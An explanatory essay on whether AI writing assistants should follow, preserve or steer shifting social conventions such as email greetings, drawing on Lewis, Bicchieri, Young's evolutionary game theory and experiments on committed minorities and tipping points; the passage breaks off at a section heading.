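# Should AI systems follow shifting social conventions or act to stabilize them?

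## What a convention is, and three policies an AI system could have

A convention is a pattern of behavior that people follow because they expect others to follow it, when a different pattern would have worked if everyone had expected that one instead. Examples include driving on the right, shaking hands, the meanings of most words and the way a letter opens. Conventions can last for centuries or give way within a few years. AI systems now take part in them on a large scale. Language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next, learned conventions from human writing and now draft a good deal of what people send each other, so the way they write can slow, speed up or redirect a change. The people who build and run AI systems therefore have to choose among three policies. A system can follow a convention as it shifts, keep to the established one, or push for a change.

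The greeting at the top of an email is partway through such a shift. The linguist Anne Curzan explained in Michigan Public's *Salutations and closings in the digital age* (2014) that "Dear" became the polite way to open a letter in the 17th century and stayed the default, with "hi" as a less formal alternative. When the makers of the email program Boomerang looked at nearly 300,000 emails, they found that "hi" was the most common opening, twice as common as "hello", with "dear" in third place (Michigan Public, 2018). Lawyers no longer share a norm for opening an email, according to Chadwick's *Hi, Dear, Good Morning?* (2020). Some take offence at a message without "Dear", while one opposing counsel told Chadwick that he found the word condescending.

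An assistant that drafts millions of letters has to put something on that line or choose to leave it blank. Models already show patterns in these choices. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) compared how six models write to library users of different standing and found that they favoured "dear" for graduate students and "regards" for staff, faculty and alumni. A model with such a habit affects far more letters than a secretary would, because a secretary writes for only one office.

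### Lewis's definition

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis in his book *Convention* (1969). He was building on David Hume, whose example was two men rowing a boat: they fall into time with each other without having promised anything. Lewis's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives it, concerns a regularity R in the behaviour of a population that keeps meeting the same kind of situation. R is a convention if these five things hold:

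1. Everyone keeps to R.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to keep to R.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way, so no serious conflict of interest divides them.
4. Provided that all but at most one person keep to R, everyone prefers that the last one keep to it too.
5. The same would be true of some alternative, R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R. If all but one kept to R′, everyone would want the last one to join.

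These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The fifth clause states what is arbitrary about conventions, while the second and fourth explain why conventions last without enforcement.

The table shows the mechanism for two lawyers, A and B, who write to each other regularly. Each gets a payoff of 1 if their greetings match and 0 if they don't. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

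| | B writes "Dear" | B writes "Hi" |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes "Dear"** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A writes "Hi"** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game, in which each participant does best by matching the others' choices. Suppose both write "Dear". If A alone changes to "Hi", A's payoff drops from 1 to 0, and the same goes for B. "Dear" is therefore each lawyer's best reply, the choice with the highest payoff given what the other is expected to do. Game theorists call a combination of mutual best replies a Nash equilibrium. The table has a second one, in which both write "Hi". Which of the two the lawyers end up in depends on their expectations, not on the payoffs alone. If A thinks B will write "Dear" with probability p, A's average payoff is p for "Dear" and 1 − p for "Hi", so "Dear" is the better choice whenever p is above one half (unequal payoffs would move that point).

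Now suppose both lawyers would be happier with "Hi", so the bottom right cell is 2, 2. If both start with "Dear", a lawyer who switches alone still drops from 1 to 0. A population can therefore keep a convention that all its members like less than the alternative, because anyone who switches first is worse off.

Philosophers have objected to nearly every clause of the definition, and a few of the objections matter for changing conventions. One is that the definition requires too much conformity. Margaret Gilbert gives the example of a circle of friends who have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, though few of them still send them. Lewis would have to say that the convention is gone. His first clause, taken strictly, would rule out every convention that is still changing, including the lawyers' greeting. But Lewis settled on a looser version, with "almost everyone"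 in place of "everyone", and allowed that a regularity can be conventional to different degrees. On that reading, "Dear" is a convention that has weakened, which seems sensible.

Wayne Davis objects that some conventions solve no coordination problem, since people mostly do not care how others dress. Greetings are a borderline case, because a lawyer may not care what greeting colleagues write but does care how the recipient will take the message. The benefit of following the convention then comes from meeting the recipient's expectation.

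Another question is whether a language model expects or prefers anything, as Lewis's clauses require of participants. Anagnou and Salge (2026) avoid this question in *In Search of Machine Normativity* by basing their account of norms only on group behaviour. They ask whether a regularity exists, whether members maintain it by reacting to one another, and whether similar groups can settle on different regularities. The question is even less pressing for conventions among people, because people who read a model's letters form expectations from them whatever goes on inside the model.

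### Social norms, laws and moral rules

Conventions are easy to confuse with social norms, and the difference matters for how an AI system affects other people when it departs from one. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes them by the beliefs that sustain them. Empirical expectations are beliefs that enough of the relevant people do something, while normative expectations are beliefs that enough of them think one ought to do it and may punish those who don't. A convention needs only empirical expectations and a preference for conforming if others do. People follow a social norm because they have both kinds of expectation.

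Her payoffs show why. Suppose strangers could greet each other by bowing, shaking hands or putting their palms together, and everyone shakes hands. If one person bows instead, that person's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Everyone else's falls from 1 to 1 − ε, where ε is too small to notice, so nobody has much reason to punish the bower. Social norms typically govern situations where someone would gain by being the only one to deviate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, and learning that the other will cooperate only makes cheating more tempting. Players who expect others to cooperate therefore need a further reason to cooperate themselves, such as the thought that others would object to cheating and might do something about it.

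Unlike both, laws are set out explicitly by a state and carry formal penalties. Moral rules are unconditional, meaning they apply whatever other people do. A club member can reasonably excuse not paying dues by saying that nobody else pays, but a soldier can't excuse an atrocity by saying that the other soldiers did it too. Bicchieri grants that the line between social norms and moral rules is open to debate.

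Real cases tend to belong to several categories at once. Which side of the road to drive on is the textbook convention, and a driver who saw most of the traffic on a road keeping left would consider doing the same. The side is also set by law nearly everywhere. A driver on the wrong side endangers other people, so they blame the driver as well as avoiding the car. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Bicchieri expects conventions to become social norms whenever breaking them harms others in this way. Endangering people is also morally wrong, whichever side a country has picked.

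Tipping resembles a convention but is a social norm. In Bicchieri's example, a traveller leaves a tip at a roadside diner and will never see the waiter again. Nothing needs coordinating, and the traveller would be richer for not tipping. The same traveller may leave nothing in a foreign country, which suggests that the tip depends on expectations about local people rather than a personal principle of generosity. The customary percentage is more like a convention, since a slightly different figure would have worked as well.

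Queueing also involves both a social norm and a convention. Waiting one's turn is a social norm, because someone who jumps the queue gains at the expense of everyone behind, and they resent it. How people keep track of turns is a convention. They can stand in a line, take numbered tickets, or ask on arrival who came last. A newcomer who mistakenly stands in line where everyone else has taken a ticket mainly inconveniences themselves.

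The email greeting started as a convention, but some people now treat it as a social norm. Lawyers who take offence at a missing "Dear" think their correspondents ought to write it. Other people see it as merely usual, or don't see it as usual at all. Bicchieri observes more generally that what is a convention to some people is a social norm to others.

### How a language model acquires conventions

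Most of a model's conventions come from its training text. During training, the model repeatedly guesses the next word in human writing, and each error leads to a small adjustment that makes the actual word more probable next time. If most formal letters open with "Dear", the model learns to give "Dear" a high probability at the start of one. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. This definition is looser than Lewis's, and it describes next-word training almost literally.

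The precedents that most influence a system depend on the mix of text it learned from. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that systems that learned mainly from English tend to default to direct, Anglophone manners. It describes one study in which leading models fell more than 40 percent short of native speakers in situations that call for taarof, the Persian etiquette of ritual offers and refusals.

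Developers then train the model further on human ratings. People compare alternative answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The tone and other qualities that raters reward can become the default for every user. This stage may partly explain the house style that researchers keep finding, although training text could also produce it. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models write formally when given no particular context. They also rely on politeness that avoids imposing on people where human writers would rather build rapport, according to *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025). When three models edited people's essays for *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), they cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent, which made the prose less personal.

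The conversation supplies the rest. An instruction, a pasted letter or the user's own phrasing can partly shift the output, without any lasting change to the model. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared requests phrased in ways associated with women's writing and with men's. Emails, job applications and resignation letters were more formal when the request used phrasing associated with men, but their politeness depended on the type of document and hardly on the user's register. So a user who writes casually may get a more casual draft that is about as polite.

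### Following, stabilizing and steering

An AI system that follows uses whatever convention the relevant people use now, and changes when they change. A system that stabilizes keeps to an established convention while others begin to depart from it. A system that steers uses or promotes a convention to bring about a change.

You can't tell from a single letter which policy produced it. An assistant that opens with "Hi" may be following its users, or its developer may want to make business writing less stiff. The policies differ in what would change the output. A following assistant would return to "Dear" if people did, while a stabilizing one would have kept using it all along. A steering assistant writes whatever serves the change that a developer, client company or user wants. Reviving "Dear" after nearly everyone had dropped it would count as steering, because it would no longer be an established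 convention to preserve.

The phrase "the relevant people" also needs to be specified. The writer, the recipient and the profession as a whole may have different habits, and in Chadwick's case two lawyers in the same dispute wanted opposite things.

Following is also ambiguous when people are divided. Suppose an assistant writes 30 percent of all letters, and people open 60 percent of the letters they write themselves with "Hi" and the rest with "Dear". If the assistant copies that proportion, 60 percent of all letters open with "Hi". If it always uses the more common greeting, the figure rises to 72 percent, and the assistant speeds up the change it was meant to follow. If a stabilizing assistant always writes "Dear", the figure falls to 42 percent, and anyone who judged the convention by the letters they received would conclude that "Dear" was still more common.

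Developers who do nothing after training are in effect stabilizing the conventions in the training data, not staying neutral, because the model's learned habits stay fixed while people's habits change. *Hatevolution* (2025), a study of how hate speech changes, cites earlier findings that models perform worse as language drifts away from their training text. Users can still get the model to adopt newer conventions within a conversation, and retraining on newer text makes it follow changes in convention with a delay, updating at each release.

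However, the training data may not reflect a convention that any group of people shared, because it mixes decades and genres. Raters' tastes also shape the model's style. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) found that people's own emails varied widely in tone, and that models' rewrites moved them toward the formal, empathetic style that models use by default. This shift can happen without anyone intending it, so it is not steering as defined above, but if a population's emails had been getting more casual, it would work against that trend.

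## Why conventions last and how they change by accident

Lewis's definition explains why nobody wants to be the first to leave a convention, but not how a population arrives at one without an agreement or switches to another when those who leave early lose out. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, the economist H. Peyton Young (1993) answered both questions with a model of people who know little about each other and occasionally make mistakes.

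### Young's model

A large population plays a coordination game over and over, two people at a time. Every round has the same steps:

1. Chance picks the two people who meet.
2. Each of them sees a random sample of the choices that others made recently. Older choices have dropped out of memory.
3. Each treats the sample as a forecast of what the partner will do and chooses the best reply to it.
4. With a small probability, written ε, a person chooses at random instead.

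Economists call the random choices mistakes, but Young's review of the field, *The Evolution of Social Norms* (2015), also attributes some of them to experiments and odd beliefs. Nobody in the model looks ahead or tries to influence anyone else.

The stag hunt is a standard example. Two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it. Either can catch hares alone, but two people hunting hares get in each other's way. Each cell lists the row hunter's payoff first.

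| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If a share p of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter earns 4p on average, and a hare hunter earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Hunting stag therefore earns more only when p is above two thirds. A person does better by switching to an alternative only when the share of others using it is above a certain level, called its switching threshold. The threshold is two thirds for Stag and one third for Hare.

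Suppose each hunter sees 30 of the last 100 choices, and nobody makes mistakes yet. A hunter whose sample contains 21 or more stag hunts will hunt stag, and one who sees 19 or fewer will hunt hare (at exactly 20, the two options are equally good). If the early choices are mixed, luck will eventually give several hunters in a row samples that favour the same choice. Their choices enter the record and make later samples more likely to favour it too. Once the last 100 choices are all hare, every sample is all hare, and nobody has a reason to hunt stag. Young (1991) showed that in coordination games the process ends in a state of this kind with probability 1, as long as each sample covers a small enough part of the record. The starting choices and luck determine which convention the population ends up with.

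Mistakes can move a population from one convention to the other. One mistaken stag hunt in an all-Hare population changes nothing, because Hare is still the best reply to a sample of 30 with a single Stag, and the mistake is soon forgotten. But if 21 stag hunts happen before the oldest is forgotten, someone may draw all 21 in one sample. That person then hunts stag deliberately, others see it, and the population can move to Stag without further mistakes. Leaving Stag is easier because it takes only 11 mistaken hare hunts. A sample of 30 that includes all 11 has 19 stag hunts, which is under two thirds.

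When mistakes are rare, 11 of them are far more likely than 21. If we ignore the many orders in which the mistakes could fall, the probabilities are roughly ε¹¹ and ε²¹, where ε is the mistake rate. At a mistake rate of 1 percent, the population leaves Stag about 10²⁰ times as readily as it leaves Hare, and the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks. So over a long enough period the hunters spend almost all their time hunting hares, whichever convention they began with. This makes Hare the stochastically stable convention. *Population Games* (Blume 1995) defines a state as stochastically stable if its share of the long-run distribution stays above zero as the mistake rate goes to zero.

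The stable convention here gives each hunter a payoff of 2, when the alternative would give each 4. A convention's survival is therefore weak evidence that it serves people well.

### Risk dominance

Hare wins because it is the safer choice for someone who has no idea what the partner will do. Against a partner who is equally likely to do either, playing Stag earns 2 on average and playing Hare earns 2.5. Game theorists call the choice with the higher average payoff against such a partner "risk dominant". In symmetric games with two choices, it takes more mistakes to leave the risk-dominant convention than to leave the other one.

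The convention people prefer can also be the stable one. The two lawyers who preferred "Hi" each got a payoff of 2 from matching on it and 1 from matching on "Dear", so "Hi" is the better choice once more than a third of correspondents use it. With samples of 30, it would take 11 mistakes to move a profession of such lawyers from "Dear" to "Hi" and 21 to move it back, which makes "Hi" the stable greeting. The result differs from the hunters' case because the payoffs from a mismatch are different. If "Hi" offends a recipient who expects "Dear", while "Dear" merely seems stiff to one who expects "Hi", the payoffs look more like those in the stag hunt. "Dear" could then be the stable greeting even though everyone would prefer that all correspondents use "Hi".

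Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published a parallel result in the same year as Young. In their model, people respond to the current behavior of the whole population rather than to a sample of past behavior, so the mistakes that overturn a convention have to come close together instead of accumulating in a record. The risk-dominant convention again prevails in the long run. Sandholm's *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory* (1998) contains a simplified version in which the odds are easy to calculate. In each period every person switches by mistake with probability ε, and then everyone adopts the best reply to the result. With 30 hunters and a mistake rate of one in ten, the population moves from Stag to Hare about once in 11,000 periods and back about once in 170 trillion. If a period is a day, those intervals are roughly 30 years and 470 billion years.

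### How long the change takes

Thirty years is a plausible life for a convention, but the figure depends on a population of only 30 people. Sandholm works out a case with 200 people, a mistake rate of one in ten and a threshold of one third, the same threshold at which the hunters leave Stag for Hare. The chance of switching conventions in any one period is about 1.5 in 10 quintillion. Even with a new period every second, the population would take about 200 billion years to reach the convention that the theory predicts.

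The wait for a convention to change by accident grows exponentially with population size, because a fixed fraction of people have to err at about the same time. Population growth makes change even less likely. Sandholm describes work with Ady Pauzner in which a slowly growing population is almost certain to keep its first convention forever if mistakes are rare enough. In a large population where anyone may meet anyone, the best forecast is that people will keep the convention they already have. Ellison reached the same conclusion in a 1993 paper that also showed when it fails.

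Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, changed who meets whom. If the hunters stand in a circle and each deals only with the person on either side, a hunter with one neighbour of each kind faces p = 1/2. This is below the two thirds that Stag requires, so that hunter hunts hare. If everyone hunts stag and two neighbours switch to Hare by mistake, each of the two now has one hare-hunting neighbour, so both stay with Hare. The people on either side of the pair also have one hare-hunting neighbour, so they switch too. The block of hare hunters grows by two people a period, and a circle of twelve has switched completely five periods after the mistake.

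Even in a circle of a million stag hunters, two neighbours switching to Hare by mistake would be enough to convert everyone. At a mistake rate of one in ten, two given neighbours make a mistake together about once in a hundred periods, and some pair in a circle of 200 would probably do so almost at once. The reverse change is still as hard as before, because a block of stag hunters among hare hunters shrinks from both ends. At least half the population would have to switch to Stag together to displace Hare. Real networks are not circles, but *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion* describes a recurring finding that small, close-knit groups speed up adoption. The new behaviour becomes established in one group and spreads from there.

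Local contact doesn't always favour the safer convention. Sandholm discusses a variant, based on work by Goyal and Janssen, in which people can use both conventions, as bilingual speakers do, at a small loss in payoff. Someone with one neighbour of each kind can then match both. With the hunters' payoffs, this would earn 3 on average, minus the loss, compared with 2.5 for Hare, so it is worthwhile if the loss is below one half. Once both neighbours can use the higher-payoff convention, the person can use it alone and avoid the loss. In this variant, the higher-payoff convention takes over.

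How long a convention lasts also depends on the kind of mistakes people make. In Binmore and Samuelson's *Muddling Through* (1994), people drop what they are doing when it earns less than they hoped for and copy someone else, rather than calculating best replies. One mistake is enough to start a shift to another convention, because luck and imperfect learning can complete it. Conventions change sooner than in Young's model, and the better-paying convention sometimes wins even when it is riskier. Still, Binmore and Samuelson call the period over which their predictions hold the "ultralong run".

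### Can mistakes select any convention?

Everything so far assumes that people are equally likely to err whatever convention they are following. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) shows that the prediction depends on that assumption. Suppose the hunters err with probability ε when Hare is the best reply but only ε² when Stag is. If ε is 1 percent, they err in one choice in a hundred under Hare and one in ten thousand under Stag. Leaving Hare still takes 21 mistakes, which has a probability of about ε²¹. Leaving Stag takes 11 of the rarer mistakes, which has a probability of about ε²². Stag is now harder to leave, so the model predicts Stag instead of Hare.

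In Bergin and Lipman's example, one convention has a payoff of 8 and a safer one has a payoff of 6. The prediction flips once the mistake rate near the higher-payoff convention falls faster than ε to the power 3/2. They also proved that for any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes, including any split of time between the conventions, some pattern of small mistake rates will produce an outcome as close to it as you like. A constant ratio between the mistake rates isn't enough to do this. If stag hunters made half as many mistakes as hare hunters, Hare would still win in the limit, because the resulting factor of 2¹¹ stays fixed while the ratio of ε¹¹ to ε²¹ keeps growing as ε shrinks.

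The objection is stronger because the patterns of mistakes that reverse the result are not far-fetched. Bergin and Lipman point out that people who already earn the game's highest payoff have little reason to experiment, while people stuck with the worse convention might try the alternative in the hope of doing better. They present this as a possibility rather than a claim about how people behave, and argue that a theory whose predictions depend on mistakes needs to explain why people make them.

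One account is that people are more careful when a mistake would lose them more. In the logit choice model, a person picks option x with probability proportional to e^(βU(x)), where U(x) is the option's expected payoff and β measures how strongly people respond to payoffs. A person who deviates alone from the Stag convention loses 4 − 3 = 1, while one who deviates alone from Hare loses 2 − 0 = 2. With β = 3, people would deviate from Stag about 4.7 percent of the time and from Hare about 0.25 percent. These rates rise as others leave, because each further person who deviates loses less, until at the threshold they lose nothing. The total loss in moving the population to the threshold is four times as large from Hare as from Stag. Young's original model, which counts all mistakes equally, makes leaving Hare only about twice as hard as leaving Stag, so logit choice strengthens the case that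 Hare is the more durable convention.

Van Damme and Weibull offered a related reply, in which people weigh the effort of avoiding mistakes against the expected loss. They too found fewer mistakes under the risk-dominant convention. But *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) concludes that this result comes from the assumption that people consider losses when deciding how careful to be, rather than from the effort that care takes. The reply therefore depends on whether people actually do consider them. According to Ille, in *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, letting mistakes depend on losses can change the predicted convention when the two sides have different stakes, as landlords and tenants do.

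People's mistakes might instead depend on how well they have been doing. *The Evolution of Conventions under Condition-Dependent Mistakes* (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2016) studies stag hunts in which people who got a lower payoff in the previous round err more. If partners tend to stay together, the convention with the higher payoff prevails, because satisfied people rarely stray from it. With moderate turnover of partners, the risk-dominant convention prevails. When partners change very often, a person who errs meets someone who still follows the old convention, and both may get low payoffs, which make further mistakes more likely. The convention with the better worst case then prevails, even if it isn't risk dominant.

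Laboratory evidence supports parts of both accounts. *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games* (2015) analysed an experiment in which people played coordination games in networks. Players chose the best reply to the current situation in 96 percent of decisions. They deviated less often when they stood to lose more by it, as logit choice implies. Their deviations also varied with the payoffs they had received, in ways related to trial and error, which is closer to Bilancini and Boncinelli's assumption. Deviations were not much clustered in time or space, so it was reasonable to treat them as roughly independent for those players, though some players deviated more than others.

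These findings make an arbitrary pattern of mistakes hard to defend, and mistake rates seem to depend on how much payoff a mistake loses. They don't establish risk dominance as a general law, because past payoffs can push behaviour the other way. Mistake rates may also depend on the situations people face, rather than being a fixed trait. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (Frydman and Nunnari, 2025) reports experiments in which people coordinated more often when the games' payoffs came from a narrower range. Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half the variability in behaviour to imprecise thinking. A population that deals with a familiar, uniform situation might therefore make fewer mistakes than one that meets the same game among many different ones.

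### What the theory predicts about real conventions

The models differ on which convention wins, but they share several predictions. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, lists three: conventions change little for long periods and then shift suddenly, people within a community behave more alike than their circumstances alone would produce, and communities with little contact have different conventions. Railway gauges are an example of the third. Young recounts that, until recently, trains between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch at the state border because New South Wales and Victoria used different gauges.

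Young and Mary Burke ran a more careful test, using a 1995 survey of several thousand Illinois farms to see how landowners and tenants divided the harvest. More than 98 percent of the share contracts gave the landowner a half, two fifths or a third. Half was customary in the north and the smaller shares in the south. In Tazewell County, in the north, nearly everyone split the harvest equally, although the best land was almost twice as productive as the worst. These exact round fractions would be an odd result of a shared cause such as local wages, though such a cause might explain a regional difference. Tenants on better land also earned more without being more productive, which suggests that custom kept the contracts from adjusting.

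The theory can also predict which of two groups a convention will favour. People who see only a few past cases are easier to push into accepting less, because a handful of tough demands can fill most of their sample. Edoardo Gallo tested this with groups of six buyers who bargained repeatedly with a computerised seller. Buyers in a network where everyone had plenty of information ended up demanding about 10 percent more than buyers in a network where most had little. Eleven of 13 groups in the well-informed network reached a stable bargain, after 33 rounds on average. The theory had not predicted that speed, which depends on how noisy people's choices are.

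The theory can't predict when a particular convention will end. Predicting even the direction of change requires knowing what people gain from matching, what each side loses from a mismatch, whom they deal with and how they make mistakes, and researchers rarely know all of these outside a laboratory. The payoffs may also change. Duelling, which is more a social norm than a convention, became deadlier as rapiers replaced broadswords and pistols replaced rapiers. The French went back to rapiers, with rules that limited serious injury, while the English and Americans kept pistols. A model of accidental change with fixed payoffs would not explain why the French made this reform.

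Its account of mistakes also leaves out people who deliberately and persistently depart from a convention. It assumes that people make mistakes independently of one another, which is doubtful if many of them rely on the same AI system.

A mixture of two conventions can also last instead of giving way to one of them. Ille argues that when a mismatch does almost no harm, deviations never become rare. If the two conventions are also about equally hard to leave, the population can hover around a mixture indefinitely, and no convention forms. Email greetings may be like this among people who don't mind how a message opens. The spread of "Hi" would then level off with "Dear" still in use, and an assistant that followed the trend because it expected "Hi" to replace "Dear" would be wrong.

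## How many committed people it takes to overturn a convention

Young's hunters change their convention only when enough of them happen to make the same mistake at about the same time. People who want a change don't have to wait for that, because they can use the new word or greeting every time, even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Researchers credit small groups with starting changes as different as slang, fashions and revolutions, according to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a primer on mathematical models.

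A committed agent is a person who always uses one convention, whatever others do. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents needed to overturn an established convention. According to critical mass theory, a committed minority just below that size converts a few people, who soon return to the old convention, while one just above it converts nearly everyone, because each convert makes the new convention more common and so helps to convert others.

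### The naming game

Much of this research uses the naming game, in which people meet in random pairs and try to call something by the same name. In laboratory versions the players earn money for matching their partner, and nobody tells them to agree as a group. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, studied a simulated version without money. Each agent knows name A, name B or both, and every encounter follows the same rules:

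1. A randomly chosen speaker says a name they know, picking at random if they know both.
2. If the listener already knows that name, both of them drop the other one.
3. If the listener doesn't know it, the listener adds it and now knows both.

A fraction p of the population always says A, and everyone else starts with B. After hearing A once, an ordinary agent knows both names. If it hears A again before B comes up, it drops B.

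In a large population, A takes over quickly once p is above a threshold of about 9.8 percent. Just below the threshold, some 65 percent of the population still knows only B, and at the threshold this share falls abruptly to zero. In a finite population A always wins eventually, because the committed agents never change. Below the threshold, however, the wait grows exponentially with population size, as it did for accidental changes. Above it, the wait grows only with the logarithm of population size, so going from a thousand people to a million roughly doubles the number of conversations each person needs.

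The threshold is this low partly because the agents give up a name easily. Xie and colleagues meant the model for situations in which people lose little by changing or change without thinking. People who lose money whenever they fail to match others might want more evidence before they switch.

### The experiment behind "25 percent"

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the theory on 194 people recruited online, in ten separate groups of 20 to 30. Each group saw one photograph of a face. In every encounter, two people typed a name for it at the same time. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. The players then saw what their partner had typed and went on to another random partner. They didn't know who their partners were or how many people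 were in the group.

A group had a convention once all but at most two of its ordinary players were using the same name. Until then, the confederates the researchers had placed in each group mostly left their answers blank, though in two of the five trials they typed a set name to speed things up. Then all the confederates in a group began typing the same alternative, such as "Mary", and continued until the game ended. The researchers picked alternatives that had often become conventions in earlier experiments. Ordinary players could not tell who was a confederate.

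Each of the five trials compared two groups of the same size, one in which confederates made up less than 25 percent and one in which they made up 25 percent or more. Confederates succeeded, meaning that more than half of the ordinary players took up the new name, in all five groups with the larger minority and in none with the smaller one. The failed minorities all made up more than 15 percent of their groups, and the largest made up 21 percent. By the last round, an average of only 6 percent of the ordinary players in these groups used the new name. Centola and colleagues report that minorities of 25 to 27 percent had won over between 72 and 100 percent of the ordinary players by the end, and that a minority of 31 percent won over everyone. Centola told Scientific American, in *The 25% Revolution*, that in one pair of 20-person groups, four confederates failed and five succeeded.

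### Why a quarter can be enough

The two names paid the same, so an ordinary player's switching threshold was one half. A committed minority of one quarter was enough because the players, like those in Young's model, saw only a sample of the group's choices. Centola and colleagues modelled each player as using whichever name came up most often in their last M encounters. With M set to 12, this rule correctly predicted about 80 percent of the names people typed.

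Suppose a quarter of a player's partners say "Mary". By luck alone, about 1.4 percent of players will have heard it in at least seven of their last 12 encounters, and another 4 percent will have heard the two names equally often. Some of these players start saying "Mary" too, which makes others more likely to hear it. Whether this process fizzles out or runs away depends on the size of the committed share, C. If q is the new name's share of everything people say, and f(q) is the probability that an ordinary player's memory favours it, then q stays level when

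q = C + (1 − C) f(q)

With a memory of 12 and ties broken by a coin toss, a committed share C of 20 percent leaves q at about 21 percent, so fewer than 2 percent of the ordinary players use the new name at any moment. The equation has a low solution like this until C reaches about 24.2 percent. Above that, the only solution is for everyone to use the new name. Centola and colleagues found the same threshold, 24.2 percent, in simulations of populations from 1,000 to 100,000.

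When people have longer memories, a few chance encounters sway them less, so the established name is harder to overturn. In the same model, the critical mass is a little over 10 percent if people remember four encounters and 40 percent if they remember 100. Xie's estimate of a tenth and Centola's of a quarter therefore disagree less than they seem to, because Xie's agents can switch after hearing another name twice, whereas Centola's players behaved as if they were basing their choices on about a dozen encounters.

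Payoffs matter at least as much. If the new name is worth twice as much to people as the old one, a committed minority of under 10 percent is enough to overturn the convention in Centola's model. If the old name is worth twice as much, the critical mass is about 43 percent by the equation above.

### What the figure does and doesn't mean

In the experiment, which tested only one game, the critical mass was somewhere between 21 and 25 percent. The researchers tried no sizes in between, and in a group of 20 each person accounts for five percentage points. The groups also played only about 45 rounds on average. In simulations of that length, minorities of 25 to 30 percent don't always win over everyone, but nearly all of them do by 100 rounds.

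The 25 percent were also unusually effective activists because they all began at once, promoted the same alternative and never gave up. The other players had no reason to care what a stranger's face was called. An opinion poll in which a quarter of people favour a change measures a much weaker commitment, since most of those people may keep following the old convention until others switch.

Centola and colleagues wrote that they did not expect 25 percent to be a universal value. Headlines publicizing the study, such as "Tipping point for large-scale social change? Just 25 percent", left out this caveat, and *Social tipping points are probably overrated* reasonably objects to how widely the number has spread as a result.

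### When most people want the change

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studied whether groups change when nearly everyone comes to prefer the alternative but nobody has been instructed to start, as Centola's confederates had been. The experiment put 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 people. Random pairs chose between blue and green over many periods. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. But in each period, each person's payoffs had some chance of changing to favor green, and eventually almost everyone would have been better off if the whole group had switched. The players knew that payoffs were changing in this way.

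Partners who chose different colours received a penalty, which grew with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour. The first people to leave blue therefore received the largest penalties. This makes the game closer to a social norm than Centola's, and the researchers describe it as one.

Let b be the extra payoff from one's preferred colour and p the maximum penalty. A person who prefers green, and who doesn't expect to influence anyone, gains by switching once the share of others choosing green passes

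0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

If b is 14 percent of p, this switching threshold is 43 percent, and if b is 40 percent of p it is 30 percent. People who expect their example to hasten the change will switch earlier, and some will go first. With a plausible spread of such expectations, the model predicted that groups would change if the threshold was below about 35 percent and stay with blue if it was higher. This figure describes when ordinary people follow, whereas Centola's critical mass is how many committed agents a change needs.

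| Condition | Threshold | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Information about what most people prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| One poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest adopters of the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |
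| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model was right about 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. It did worse in the other five, where the threshold was 43 percent throughout and 16 of 30 groups changed anyway. Andreoni and colleagues attribute these changes to expectations, since a poll shows people that others are ready to move and so makes moving first seem less futile. That is plausible, and the model has a term for expectations, but they inferred the size of the effect from the groups' behaviour afterwards. The experiment is therefore better evidence that payoffs and expectations matter than that anyone could have predicted these changes.

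*Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' own summary on VoxEU, reports that the share of people choosing green never passed 20 percent in the standard game, and calls such an outcome a "conformity trap". The groups that set their own penalties mostly created this trap themselves. Players who still preferred blue began by choosing high penalties for mismatches. Players who preferred green then raised theirs too, apparently to avoid the costs of a messy transition. People were especially likely to raise penalties after losing a lot from their own mismatches.

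Even in groups that switched, most of the people who went first would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout. These first movers tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity. Rewarding early adopters produced several of them in every group, but half the groups still failed to change because too few others followed. Faster feedback reduced the number of attempts, probably because first movers quickly saw how few others had joined them.

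### When a convention marks a group

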